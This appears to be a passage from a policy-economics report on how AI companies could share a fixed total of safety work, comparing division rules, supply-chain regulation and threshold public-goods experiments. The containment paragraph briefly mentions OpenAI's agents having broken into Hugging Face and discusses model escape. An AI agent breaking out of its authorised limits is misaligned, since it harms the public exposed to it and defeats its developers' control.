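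Another exception arises when members want safety so badly that they spend all of any gain on more of it. Olson and Zeckhauser suggest that this can happen in an all-out war. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew. After a severe AI accident, companies might similarly add to one another's efforts for a while instead of relying on them. Even then, according to Olson and Zeckhauser, the total would be too low as long as members still valued additional safety, because each would ignore the benefit to the others.

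The large firm would also cut back by exactly 40 only if it could see the small firm's contribution and that contribution could substitute for its own. AI companies seldom publish what they contribute, so a rival could not respond so precisely. Cash from the small firm also cannot replace access to the large firm's unreleased models.

### When the total is the wrong thing to count

So far, we have assumed that only the total matters, so 60 units from one firm and 40 from another are as good as 100 from either. Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1983 that many shared goods do not work this way. He imagined an island where each landowner builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. Water comes in over the lowest section, so the island's protection depends on the landowner who builds the least. For other goods, only the best contribution counts. If several laboratories look for a vaccine against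 the same disease, the world may need only one that works.

The two firms behave differently in each case, even with the same valuations and costs.

| Protection depends on | Voluntary outcome | Efficient outcome | Protection if the firms provide 150 and 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 100, all from the large firm | 225 in total | 225 |
| The weakest contributor | At most 25 from each | 56.25 from each | 75 |
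| The best contributor | 100 from the large firm, or 25 from the small one | 225 from one firm | 150 |

With a weakest-contributor good, the small firm will pay for no more than 25 units, and the large firm will match it because anything more would be wasted. But if each expects the other to provide only 5, both will provide 5. Forcing the small firm to do more works well here. If a regulator raises its contribution from 25 to 40, the large firm will also go up to 40, since it wanted more protection all along and the extra money is no longer wasted. The large firm could also pay a third of the cost of every unit the small firm adds above 25. Both would then choose to provide 56.25, and both would be better off.

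With best-contributor goods, where only the largest contribution counts, firms have a reason to wait for each other. The large firm gains 100 whether it pays for 100 units itself or uses the small firm's 25 units for free, so it may hold back in the hope that the small firm will go first. A rule that splits the total evenly would not solve this, because 112.5 units from each firm provide no more protection than 112.5 units from one.

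Safety research lies between a sum and a best-contributor good. Once someone publishes a reliable method for detecting deception in models, every developer can use it, and a second method that works less well adds little. But nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed, so several attempts raise the chance that one will. Small findings also accumulate. Setting a total for research spending is therefore sensible, as long as the division rule does not split the money among projects too small to achieve anything.

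Only part of evaluation capacity can be added up across companies. Evaluators' hours add up if evaluators can move from one company to another, so an industry could reasonably set a total number of qualified people. Access to models does not, because giving evaluators twice the access they need at Anthropic would not help them find a flaw in a Google model. A total or average for access could therefore look adequate even if one company gave evaluators no access.

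Containment, which means keeping a model within its authorised limits and safe from theft, comes closest to Hirshleifer's sea wall. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it made no difference how well other companies had confined theirs. Suppose ten companies must together spend $1 billion on containment. Nine could exceed that total while the tenth spent nothing, and the public would still be exposed to the tenth company's models. A minimum standard for every company suits this problem better than a total. The standard should probably rise with a model's abilities, because the damage from an escape depends on what the model can do.

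### What competition changes

Free riding is worse among AI companies than among military allies because the companies compete with each other. An ally normally wants the others to survive and the alliance to grow. Olson and Zeckhauser contrast this with a market of a few large firms, where each firm knows that its competitors would gain if it went bankrupt. A company that puts staff or chips into shared safety work therefore loses more than the money they cost, because its rivals can put their own staff and chips into their next products.

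Suppose that in the two-firm example, a firm also loses 0.25 in market position to its rival for every unit it provides. A unit now costs the large firm 1.25, so it stops when the total reaches 64 instead of 100. If the loss of position is as large as the direct cost, it stops at 25. The efficient total for the two firms together is still 225, because one firm's lost position is the other's gain. If both provide the same amount, neither loses position. This gives rivals a reason, which allies don't have, to want a rule that binds all of them.

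In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), writing at OpenAI, describe the same problem in words. They argue that customers, courts and regulators give AI companies some incentive to be careful, but apparently a weaker one than in other industries. Buyers, for example, have difficulty judging how safe a complex model is. Careful development also takes time, and being first can bring secret or patented technology, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware and talent. Many companies may end up with more risk than they would like because none of them wants to slow down alone.

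The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may bring none. A company that comes later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if that is worth more than a head start, there is less pressure to cut corners. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit, which they think is false but useful for studying a pessimistic case. Companies face the same pressure even if there is no finish line and they only want to stay ahead of each other year after year.

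Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- Developers trust one another.
- All of them gain a lot if they cooperate.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that exploits the others' cooperation gains little.
- All of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A division rule that inspectors could enforce would help mainly with the third and fourth, by ensuring that no company contributes alone. An announcement does this less well. Sam Altman's promise to match Dario Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators reduced what Anthropic risked by going first only to the extent that OpenAI then gave its evaluators comparable access.

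### Safety along the supply chain

One company often develops a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a customer such as a hospital or law firm. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) studies how a safety rule for one of these companies affects the other. In the paper's model, the developer first chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The second company can then raise both but not lower them, and the companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the general-purpose model, the finished product, or both.

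In the paper's simplest case, revenue equals performance plus safety, the companies split revenue equally, and each pays the square of what it adds to either quality. The paper's formulas give these results.

| Rule | Safety of the general model | Safety of the finished product | Model maker's net gain | Specialist's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Finished product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3875 | 0.2275 |
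| General model must reach 0.5 and finished product 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

The product already reached 0.5 without the minimum of 0.4, but the minimum still reduces how much safety the product loses if the model maker invests less. Without the rule, the specialist adds 0.25 regardless of what the model maker has done, so if the model maker dropped its own 0.25, the product would lose all of it. With the rule, the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4 from wherever it starts. The model maker can then cut its safety investment to zero and the product loses only 0.1, because the specialist's extra 0.15 replaces part of the 0.25 withdrawn.

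This is worse than the crowding out in the two-firm example, where the total stayed at 100. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but sets no rules for their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

A rule for both companies can have the opposite effect. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more. Each would have liked the other to invest more from the start, but without a rule to make promises binding, neither could trust one, because the specialist would always have gained by doing less once the model maker had invested.

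Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of their model with quadratic costs of this type, some weak rule backfires if the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. The harmful rules never require more safety than the market would have reached without them, and their range can be narrow. A rule that applies only to the model maker never backfires. The paper contains no measurements of real companies, and they present it as proof that the effect is possible, not as a policy recommendation. They add that competition between model makers might weaken the effect, because specialists could choose a safer supplier.

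The result also depends on what the rule measures. In the simplest case, the model maker earns the same return on each unit of safety however much the specialist adds. It would therefore have no reason to cut back if the regulator fixed the specialist's own contribution instead of the safety level of the finished product. This favours a division rule that states each company's share as its own contribution, not as a result that another company's work can help it reach.

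Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring in a model with one provider and several competing downstream firms. Minimum safety levels for either the provider or the firms raise safety investment, although strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result partly to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Backfiring remained when Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over how to split revenue, but their companies bargain before investing. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so it may invest in safety because it expects customers to pay less if it skimps.

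Competition also has a better effect on safety in this model than in Askell and colleagues' account. A downstream firm that reduces its accidents lowers its costs and takes sales from its rivals, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may still invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full value of a safer model. Competition can therefore encourage a company to make its own product safer while discouraging it from paying for safety work that its rivals can use.

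Tsoy restricts the model to everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. The agency loses reputation when its chatbot makes mistakes, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who were never its customers, so the same incentive would do much less to prevent one.

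## Rules for dividing a fixed total

A binding requirement stops free riding only if each company knows how much of the total it must provide. Companies or governments could divide the total by size, wealth, risk, benefit or cost, and these methods usually give different shares. Countries faced the same problem in the climate negotiations of the 1990s. Ringius, Torvanger and Underdal (2000), in *Burden Differentiation*, separate a general principle, such as "those who can pay more should", from the formula that turns it into amounts and the indicator that supplies the data. They warn that parties who agree on a principle may still disagree on a formula.

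Suppose four new firms, again called A to D, must together provide 100 units of safety work. Their revenues are 60, 25, 10 and 5, and they use 40, 40, 15 and 5 units of computing power to train their models.

| Division rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Revenue | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Revenue above an exemption of 10 | 76.9 | 23.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Revenue, with a ceiling of 40 on any share | 40 | 37.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
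| Training compute | 40 | 40 | 15 | 5 |

A's share ranges from 25 to 76.9 units, and D's from nothing to 25.

### Equal amounts

According to Ringius and colleagues, international negotiators usually start from equal obligations, and anyone who wants a different division has to argue for it. An equal split requires only a list of members, so the firms have no revenue or compute figures to dispute. If the firms were alike, an equal split would also be hard to call unfair. But D would have to provide five units for every unit of revenue it earns, twelve times A's rate.

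Countries differ in size even more than these firms do, so they seldom consider equal absolute amounts except for procedural duties and outright bans. They usually take "equal" to mean an equal percentage, such as every country cutting its emissions by the same fraction. For AI companies, requiring an equal percentage of revenue is the same as dividing the total in proportion to revenue.

### Ability to pay

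Dividing the total according to revenue takes the most from the firms that can usually best afford it, and is less likely to put a small developer out of business. However, a firm with high revenue may have no profit. *Race to a Trillion*, a newsletter article on financial documents that the Wall Street Journal published in April 2026, reports that OpenAI expects to lose $85 billion in 2028 even as its revenue grows. A rule based on profit would charge it nothing that year. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a laboratory could train a hazardous model before it has sold anything. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count all of Meta's revenue, most of which comes from advertising, or only what Meta earns from AI.

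Exempting part of each firm's revenue protects small firms. If the first 10 units of revenue don't count, A has 50 units left and B has 15, so their shares of the total are 76.9 and 23.1 units. B's share is slightly smaller than before, even though C and D now have none, because the exemption removes a larger fraction of B's revenue than of A's. A regulator could instead exempt only firms with revenue of 10 or less and count all the revenue of larger firms, but a firm's share would then jump when it crossed the threshold. If C's revenue grew from 10 to 11, its share would rise from 0 to 11.5 units, compared with 1.5 if every firm's first 10 units were exempt.

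A ceiling limits how much the largest firm must provide. A ceiling of 40 units shifts 20 of A's 60 units to the other firms, so each of them provides 50% more than it would under plain division by revenue. This looks regressive, because A then provides 0.67 units per unit of revenue and the others provide 1.5. The argument for a ceiling is that when a group depends on one member for most of its safety work, that member can threaten to leave or demand control over how the group spends the money.

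### Contribution to the risk

Ringius and colleagues use the word "guilt" for the principle that parties should pay in proportion to their part in causing a problem. Its best-known form is "the polluter pays". For AI companies, one possible measure of that part is training compute, since the models trained with the most compute tend to be the most capable. Dividing the total in proportion to compute would charge B as much as A, although B earns less than half as much. A firm would also pay more when it trains a larger model, which gives it a reason to consider the added risk.

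Compute is a poor measure of risk. If a regulator divides the requirement by compute, a careful firm and a careless one that use the same amount get equal shares, and a firm that finds a more efficient training method gets a smaller share even if its model is just as dangerous. The regulator could base shares on safety incidents instead, but this would give firms a reason to hide them.

The principle also doesn't specify what period to count. Ringius and colleagues ask whether guilt accumulates, and for how long. Climate negotiators have generally not blamed countries for damage that nobody could have foreseen, although a country that continues the harmful activity once the danger is known loses that excuse. An AI company could similarly argue that it shouldn't be blamed for models it trained before anyone had recognised a particular danger.

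For real companies, the choice between revenue and compute could matter a great deal. *Race to a Trillion* puts annualised revenue in early April 2026 at $30 billion for Anthropic and $24 billion for OpenAI, so OpenAI would pay 44 per cent of a bill the two split by revenue. The same article states that OpenAI projects $121 billion of compute spending by 2028, while Anthropic's training costs peak at about $30 billion. If they split the bill by those amounts, OpenAI would pay 80 per cent, though this exaggerates the difference somewhat because Anthropic's figure covers only training.

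### Benefit received

A group could also divide the cost of safety work in proportion to how much each party benefits. In the previous section's two-firm example, sharing the cost of every unit this way led both firms to want the efficient total. If the public valued the work as much as the two firms combined, taxpayers would pay half the cost under the same rule.

Dividing the total by benefit gives firms an incentive to understate their benefits, and it also raises a moral objection. Ringius and colleagues expect climate negotiators to reject this rule because it would charge the most vulnerable countries most, and many of them are poor and harmed by other countries' pollution. Likewise, a hospital may gain a lot from safer AI because an AI failure could harm its patients, but few people would think it should therefore pay more than the developer.

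Benefits are easier to measure when companies need different amounts of the same facility. Economists call this case the airport problem. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) describes airlines that share a runway. A runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves smaller ones at no extra cost, so the airlines need only one, but they have to divide its cost.

Suppose the four AI firms want to share a secure test facility. A facility large enough for A's models costs 100, while B, C and D need only facilities costing 50, 20 and 10. A common solution is to split the cost of each part of the facility equally among the firms that need it.

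| Part of the facility | Cost | Firms that need it | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 10 | A, B, C, D | 2.5 |
| From 10 to 20 | 10 | A, B, C | 3.3 |
| From 20 to 50 | 30 | A, B | 15 |
| From 50 to 100 | 50 | A | 50 |

Under a simple rule for airport landing charges, D pays 2.5, C 5.8, B 20.8 and A 70.8. In *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, Littlechild and Owen proved in 1973 that this rule gives exactly the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a general method for dividing a joint cost. If the firms arrive one at a time and each pays for whatever enlargement it needs, a firm's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders of arrival. Four firms can arrive in 24 orders. C arrives first in six of them and pays 20. In two others it comes second, after D, and pays 10 to enlarge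 D's facility. In the remaining 16, A or B has already paid for everything C needs. C's average is therefore (6 × 20 + 2 × 10)/24, or 5.8.

Under this rule, a firm's payment does not depend on how much more the larger firms need. If A's next model requires a facility costing 200, A pays the additional 100 alone. Thomson reports a proof by Moulin and Shenker that this is the only rule that has this property and charges equal amounts to firms with equal needs. Small developers would probably care a lot about this property, because the most advanced companies determine how elaborate the tests must be.

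Thomson requires every rule to meet a no-subsidy condition, under which no group of firms pays more than its own facility would cost. An equal split violates this condition because D would pay 25 for a facility it could build alone for 10. Division by training compute also violates it, because B, C and D would together pay 60 when they could build their own facility without A for 50. Division by revenue meets the condition here because B, C and D would together pay only 40.

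Several rules besides the Shapley value meet the condition. Dividing the total in proportion to what each firm's own facility would cost gives 55.6, 27.8, 11.1 and 5.6. Making the payments as equal as the condition allows gives 50, 30, 10 and 10, so D saves nothing by joining. Making the savings as equal as possible, without paying anyone to join, gives 75, 25, 0 and 0. All three rules arguably treat the firms equally, but they equalise different things.

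The airport comparison best fits fixed costs, such as those of a secure building or a set of test questions. The firms could divide these costs by the Shapley value. They cannot share staff and computing time in the same way, so each firm could pay for those according to its use.

### Least total cost

So far we have assumed that a unit of safety work costs the same whoever provides it. In practice, it may cost much less for a large developer with its own evaluation team than for a small one that has to hire its first evaluator. Suppose that providing x units costs a firm cx²/2, where c is 1 for A and B, 2 for C and 4 for D. The marginal cost is then cx, so each additional unit costs a firm more than the last.

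The total cost is lowest when one more unit would cost every firm the same. Otherwise, the group could save money by moving work from a firm where an extra unit costs more to one where it costs less. If λ is this common cost, A and B each provide λ, C provides λ/2 and D provides λ/4. These shares must add up to 100, so A and B provide 36.4 each, C provides 18.2 and D provides 9.1, at a total cost of 1,818. An equal split costs 2,500, and D bears half of it. Dividing by revenue costs 2,263, because A takes on more work than it can do cheaply.

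Least cost is a weak principle of fairness. B would provide as much as A despite its lower revenue, and any firm that became better at safety work would be assigned more of it. Firms would also have a reason to exaggerate their costs. But the group can decide who does the work separately from who pays for it.

### Tradable obligations

Suppose the group sets shares by revenue but lets the firms trade them. A can pay B to provide some of A's units, and B's extra work then counts towards A's share. The price settles at 36.4 per unit if no firm can influence it.

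| Firm | Share | Provides | Trade | Cost without trade | Cost with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36.4 | buys 23.6 | 1,800 | 1,521 |
| B | 25 | 36.4 | sells 11.4 | 313 | 248 |
| C | 10 | 18.2 | sells 8.2 | 100 | 33 |
| D | 5 | 9.1 | sells 4.1 | 50 | 17 |

Every firm is better off, and the total cost falls from 2,263 to the minimum of 1,818. If the group had started from equal shares, each firm would provide the same amount as in the table, but D would have to buy 15.9 units, and its cost would be 744 instead of 17. Because trade determines who does the work, the initial shares affect only how much each firm pays, and a group can choose its division rule for fairness without making the work more expensive.

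The initial shares would still be controversial. One way to distribute tradable quotas is grandfathering, which bases them on past behaviour. Ringius and colleagues doubt that climate negotiators would accept past emissions as grounds for a right to keep polluting. Grandfathering safety obligations would give the largest ones to the companies that had voluntarily done the most safety work.

Trading would also work poorly with only four firms. In the example, A is the only buyer, so it could hold the price down, and B might refuse to sell to a competitor. Buyers and sellers would both accept cheap, low-quality units because the buyer wants only the credit, so an independent party would have to check the work. Model access and containment should not be tradable, because one firm's provision cannot replace another's.

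### Combining principles

Ringius and colleagues conclude that no single principle is likely to win enough support for a climate agreement. They suggest equal obligations within groups of similar countries, larger obligations for groups with more wealth or responsibility, and exemptions for the poorest. Countries could still bargain hard over where one group ends and the next begins. Climate Strategies' *Fairness in the eyes of Parties to the Paris Agreement* reports that negotiators disagree considerably over how to interpret and weight responsibility, capability and need.

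AI companies could blend two measures with fixed weights. Weighting revenue and compute equally would give A, B, C and D shares of 50, 32.5, 12.5 and 5. Most of the lobbying would be over the weights. Each percentage point of weight moved from revenue to compute lowers A's share by 0.2 units and raises B's by 0.15 and C's by 0.05. D has no stake in the weights because its share stays the same.

Fairness is only part of what makes a rule acceptable. *Criteria for Evaluation of Burden-sharing Rules in International Climate Policy* (Torvanger and Ringius, 2002) proposes nine tests for such rules, of which three concern fairness and six are operational.

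### Filling a gap

A group that relies on pledges may need a division rule only for the amount the pledges don't cover. Suppose the four firms pledge 30, 20, 5 and 0, which leaves a gap of 45. Splitting the 45 by revenue, the obvious method, is unfair to B.

| Firm | Share by revenue | Pledge | Gap split by revenue: extra | Gap split by revenue: total | Pledges credited: extra | Pledges credited: total |
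|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 27 | 57 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 25 | 20 | 11.25 | 31.25 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 5 | 5 |

B pledged four fifths of its share, the most of any firm relative to revenue, and ends up 6.25 units above that share. The other three firms end up below theirs. The group avoids this by crediting earlier pledges, so each firm owes only its share minus what it has already pledged.

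Crediting also improves the incentive to pledge. Without it, each additional unit that B pledges reduces its part of the gap by only 0.25 units, so its total contribution rises by 0.75 units. D's rises by 0.95. Firms that care only about minimizing their own contributions would therefore pledge nothing, and the group would have to divide the whole 100 units by the formula. With crediting, a firm can pledge up to its full share without increasing its final contribution. It may even benefit from pledging early, for example if that lets it choose between giving money and giving staff.

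A firm might also pledge more than its share. If B pledges 30, the gap falls to 35, but the other three firms are together 40 units short of their shares. The group could let B withdraw 5 units, so that every firm provides exactly its share. Or it could keep B's pledge at 30 and reduce what its competitors still owe by an eighth, so that they benefit from B's extra 5 units.

The group must also decide which past work deserves credit. Ringius and colleagues ask whether a country such as France could claim credit for emission cuts that were a side effect of policies with other aims. Negotiators had not agreed on an answer, though most seemed to want some evidence that the cuts were intentional. The same question arises for safety training that an AI company would have done anyway.

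The company that causes a delivery gap should have to make it up first, and the group should turn to the others only if that company cannot. If B delivers only 10 of the 20 units it pledged, dividing the missing 10 by revenue would make A provide 6 of them, although A did nothing wrong.

### Orphan shares

If D goes bankrupt, the other three can easily absorb its 5 units. Under division by revenue, A's share rises to 63.2, B's to 26.3 and C's to 10.5. But if A fails, B would owe 62.5, C 25 and D 12.5, two and a half times what each owed before. A failure that large might coincide with trouble across the industry, when the survivors would be least able to take on larger shares.

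A ceiling can make this worse. If A fails and the ceiling is 40, B owes 40, C owes 40 and D owes 20, so C and D each provide four times their revenue. If B also failed, C and D together could be required to provide only 80 of the 100. Any rule with ceilings or exemptions needs a backup for such cases, such as a government guarantee or a reserve that the firms build up in good years. A reserve of 10 units would cover C's share for a year, but A's for only two months.

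Reducing the total when a firm leaves makes sense only if its departure also reduces what is needed. In the test facility example, if A leaves, the others need a facility costing only 50, and under the Shapley value B, C and D pay 38.3, 8.3 and 3.3. B's bill nearly doubles even though the facility costs half as much, because A no longer helps pay for the parts B uses. If D leaves instead, the facility must stay the same size, and each remaining firm pays 0.8 more. A bankrupt developer's models may also remain in use, in which case the safety work is still needed but the firm that should pay for it is gone.

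### Changing the base to pay less

Companies can reduce their shares by changing whatever the rule measures, for example by merging or splitting up. Under an equal split, A and B together owe 50, but if they merged they would be one firm out of three and owe 33.3. With a ceiling of 40, the same merger would cut their joint share from 77.5 to 40 and leave C and D to provide the other 60. With an exemption, a company can gain by splitting up instead. If A divided itself into six companies with revenues of 10 each, none of them would owe anything, and B would have to provide all 100 units.

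Proportional division avoids these problems because two firms owe the same total whether or not they merge. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) finds that, within the family of rules it studies, only the proportional rule gives no advantage to merging or splitting. The result is about dividing a sum of money, but it carries over to dividing a burden because merging and splitting neither raise nor lower the combined share under the proportional rule. A regulator that wants to keep an exemption could count all companies under common ownership as one, which would stop A's trick but would not prevent a genuine merger.

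Firms can also move revenue or compute between themselves without merging. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) studies rules under which no group can change its combined amount by doing this. These include the proportional rule and blends of several measures whose weights do not depend on how the measures are spread among the firms. The half-and-half mix of revenue and compute therefore qualifies, but a rule with an exemption does not. An equal split also qualifies because it ignores both measures, though it still rewards mergers.

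None of these rules prevents a firm from hiding part of its base. If B reports revenue of 20 instead of 25, its share falls to 21.1 and A's rises to 63.2. A fixed total at least gives competitors a reason to check B's accounts, which they would not have if every firm owed a set percentage of its own revenue.

The firms may also calculate revenue differently without hiding anything. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, reports that when a customer buys $1 of AI services through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its 20-cent share. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* notes that both methods comply with US accounting rules. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) attributes the difference to who controls the customer relationship and is responsible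 for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the seller even when a cloud company handles the sale.

According to Albergotti's source, OpenAI's annualised revenue would have been up to $8 billion higher under the method that counts the full sale. Adding the full $8 billion to the April figures would give OpenAI $32 billion against Anthropic's $30 billion. OpenAI's share of a bill split between the two companies would then rise from 44 to 52 per cent, so the accounting method alone could determine which one pays more.

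The measurement period also matters, because annualised revenue projects a few recent weeks or months over a whole year and so makes a fast-growing company look larger than its yearly accounts do. Dong (2026), in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, states that Anthropic earned about $4.6 billion in 2025 while announcing an annualised figure of more than $9 billion. Press reports can also be wrong. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's figure at $50 billion, days after other reports had said nearly $70 billion. A division rule would need its own definition of revenue and audited figures for a completed year.

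Audits cost even honest firms money. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, examine this problem for creditors who divide a bankrupt firm's remaining assets and are tempted to claim too much. A creditor must stand to lose at least as much by lying as the most it could gain, but proving an honest claim must not cost more than the claim brings in. Zumer and colleagues conclude that courts cannot decide how much proof to demand without considering which division rule they use.

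AI firms under a safety requirement would be tempted to report too little instead of too much, so the paper's numerical limits do not apply to them directly, but penalties would still need to match the division rule. Under division by revenue, hiding one unit of revenue saves A about 0.4 units of safety work, B 0.75 and D 0.95. If auditors find hidden revenue half of the time, they must charge D at least 1.9 units for each unit they find, including the amount it avoided, or D will expect to gain by hiding it. D owes only 5 units of safety work, and a thorough audit might cost more than that. Exempting the smallest firms could then save money overall, although it would bring back the incentive for firms to split.

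## Experiments and surveys on contributing to a shared target

Economists use threshold public-goods games to study how people divide a fixed total. In these games, every player loses money if the group's contributions fall short of a target. They resemble an aggregate requirement because the experimenter sets only the total, and the players have to work out who pays how much.

### The basic game

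*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that many later studies adapt. Six players receive €40 each and play ten rounds. In each round, a player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, all players keep the money they have not contributed. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability they know from the start. Players do not get their contributions back in either case.

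An equal split of the €120 would cost each player €20, half the endowment. Whether that is worth paying depends on the probability of loss, which Milinski and colleagues set at 90, 50 or 10 per cent.

| Probability of loss | Average kept if nobody contributes | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Most a player would pay to complete the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €20 |
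| 10% | €36 | €20 | €4 |

The last column is for a player who has paid nothing so far and cares only about average earnings. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90 per cent version, reports that only about half of the groups in the original experiment reached the target even at that risk, and that most groups across all risk levels failed. Failing is sensible at a 10 per cent risk, because the players do better on average by keeping their money. At 90 per cent it is an expensive mistake, since a group that stops at €110 has paid nearly the full target and will probably lose the rest of its money too.

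For an AI company, a legal total without a penalty would resemble the 10 per cent game, unless the company expected to suffer from an accident that the safety work was meant to prevent.

### Announcing pledges

Players in the original game could not tell one another what they planned to do. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues tested whether pledges would help. They assigned 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany, to 40 groups of six and set the risk of loss at 50 per cent. A computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took €2 per round from every player. In the other half, it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three, leaving three "poor" players with €28 each and three "rich" players with €40 each at the start of round 4. In half of the groups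 of each kind, players could then make non-binding pledges before rounds 4 and 8 about how much they intended to contribute.

| Groups that reached €120 | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In total, 7 of the 20 groups without pledges reached the target, compared with 13 of the 20 with pledges. If pledges had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in nine, though Tavoni and colleagues call the improvement dramatic.

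A more recent experiment suggests that the effect is real. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a similar game with 40 groups of six in Perth, Australia. Each player started with $40 and lost 90 per cent of what remained if the group missed the target, the same average loss as a 90 per cent risk of losing everything. Before rounds 1 and 6, players proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions. When the target was a known $120, nine of ten groups reached it, compared with about half of Milinski's groups at the same average loss. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with pledges in which every group facing a known target succeeded. The players and places differed, so pledges may not explain the whole improvement.

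Players in Tavoni's experiment mostly kept their pledges. Equal groups pledged an average of €29.60 for the last three rounds and gave €30. They had good reason to, because once a group was close to the €120 target, a player who broke a pledge risked losing more than they saved. Everyone could also see each player's contributions after every round. AI companies' pledges to outside safety work have mostly lacked both this incentive and this visibility.

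Communication other than pledges can also be useful. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could share their feelings and expectations. The messages had no effect on determined free riders, but helped by making the other players less likely to give up when the group fell behind.

### Rich and poor players

In Tavoni's unequal groups, the players had to contribute another €84 after round 3. If all six paid €14, the rich would finish with €26 each and the poor with €14. But the poor would also average €14 if everyone stopped paying and took the 50 per cent risk, so they gained nothing from an equal split. If the rich each paid €20 and the poor €8, everyone would finish with €20. The poor would then gain €6 on average, and the rich would be no better off on average than if everyone had stopped paying. Any division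 between these two would benefit all six.

Successful groups chose something close to the second division, in effect crediting the poor with the payments the computer had taken earlier. Counting those payments, rich and poor players contributed about €20 each. The poor therefore received nearly all of the average gain, while the rich mainly exchanged a gamble for a certain €20. In groups that failed, the rich contributed €12.83 over the whole game and the poor €18.17.

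In round 4, the first in which players could choose their own contributions, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich is decisive. However, rich players who gave a lot in round 4 may have been more generous throughout, in which case their groups might have succeeded even if those players had started giving later.

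### When nobody knows how much is enough

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied how players contribute when they do not know the target. Their 400 students played in groups of ten and contributed poker chips. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip the group contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If the group missed the target, each player lost €15, or in some groups a random amount between €10 and €20. Half the groups knew the target was 150 chips. The others knew only that the target would be set between 100 and 200 chips by spinning a computerised wheel after they had contributed.

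Before contributing, everyone proposed a group total and made a non-binding pledge.

| Average per group, in chips | Proposed total | Sum of pledges | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known target, known loss | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Known target, uncertain loss | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Uncertain target, known loss | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Uncertain target, uncertain loss | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Of the 20 groups that knew the target, 18 reached it. In each of the two that failed, one player contributed far less than promised. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain target, 16 contributed so little that they were sure to miss it, and the other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of missing it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

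Groups that did not know the target needed 200 chips to be safe, so in the third row the pledge gap is 42 chips (200 − 158) and the delivery gap is 81 (158 − 77). These players pledged slightly more than those who knew the target but delivered about half as much.

Players have a stronger incentive to contribute when they know the target. If the target is known to be 150 and the other nine players give 15 chips each, a player who gives nothing saves €5.25 after subtracting lost returns, but loses €15. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group plans to provide all 200, withholding one expensive chip saves €0.95 and raises the chance of a €15 loss by only one percentage point, which costs €0.15 on average. Every player has the same reason to withhold chips, so the plan fails.

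More generally, if the target lies somewhere in a range of R chips, withholding one chip costs an average of €15/R. Players gain by withholding it when that cost is less than €0.95, or when R is more than 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction by varying the range in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

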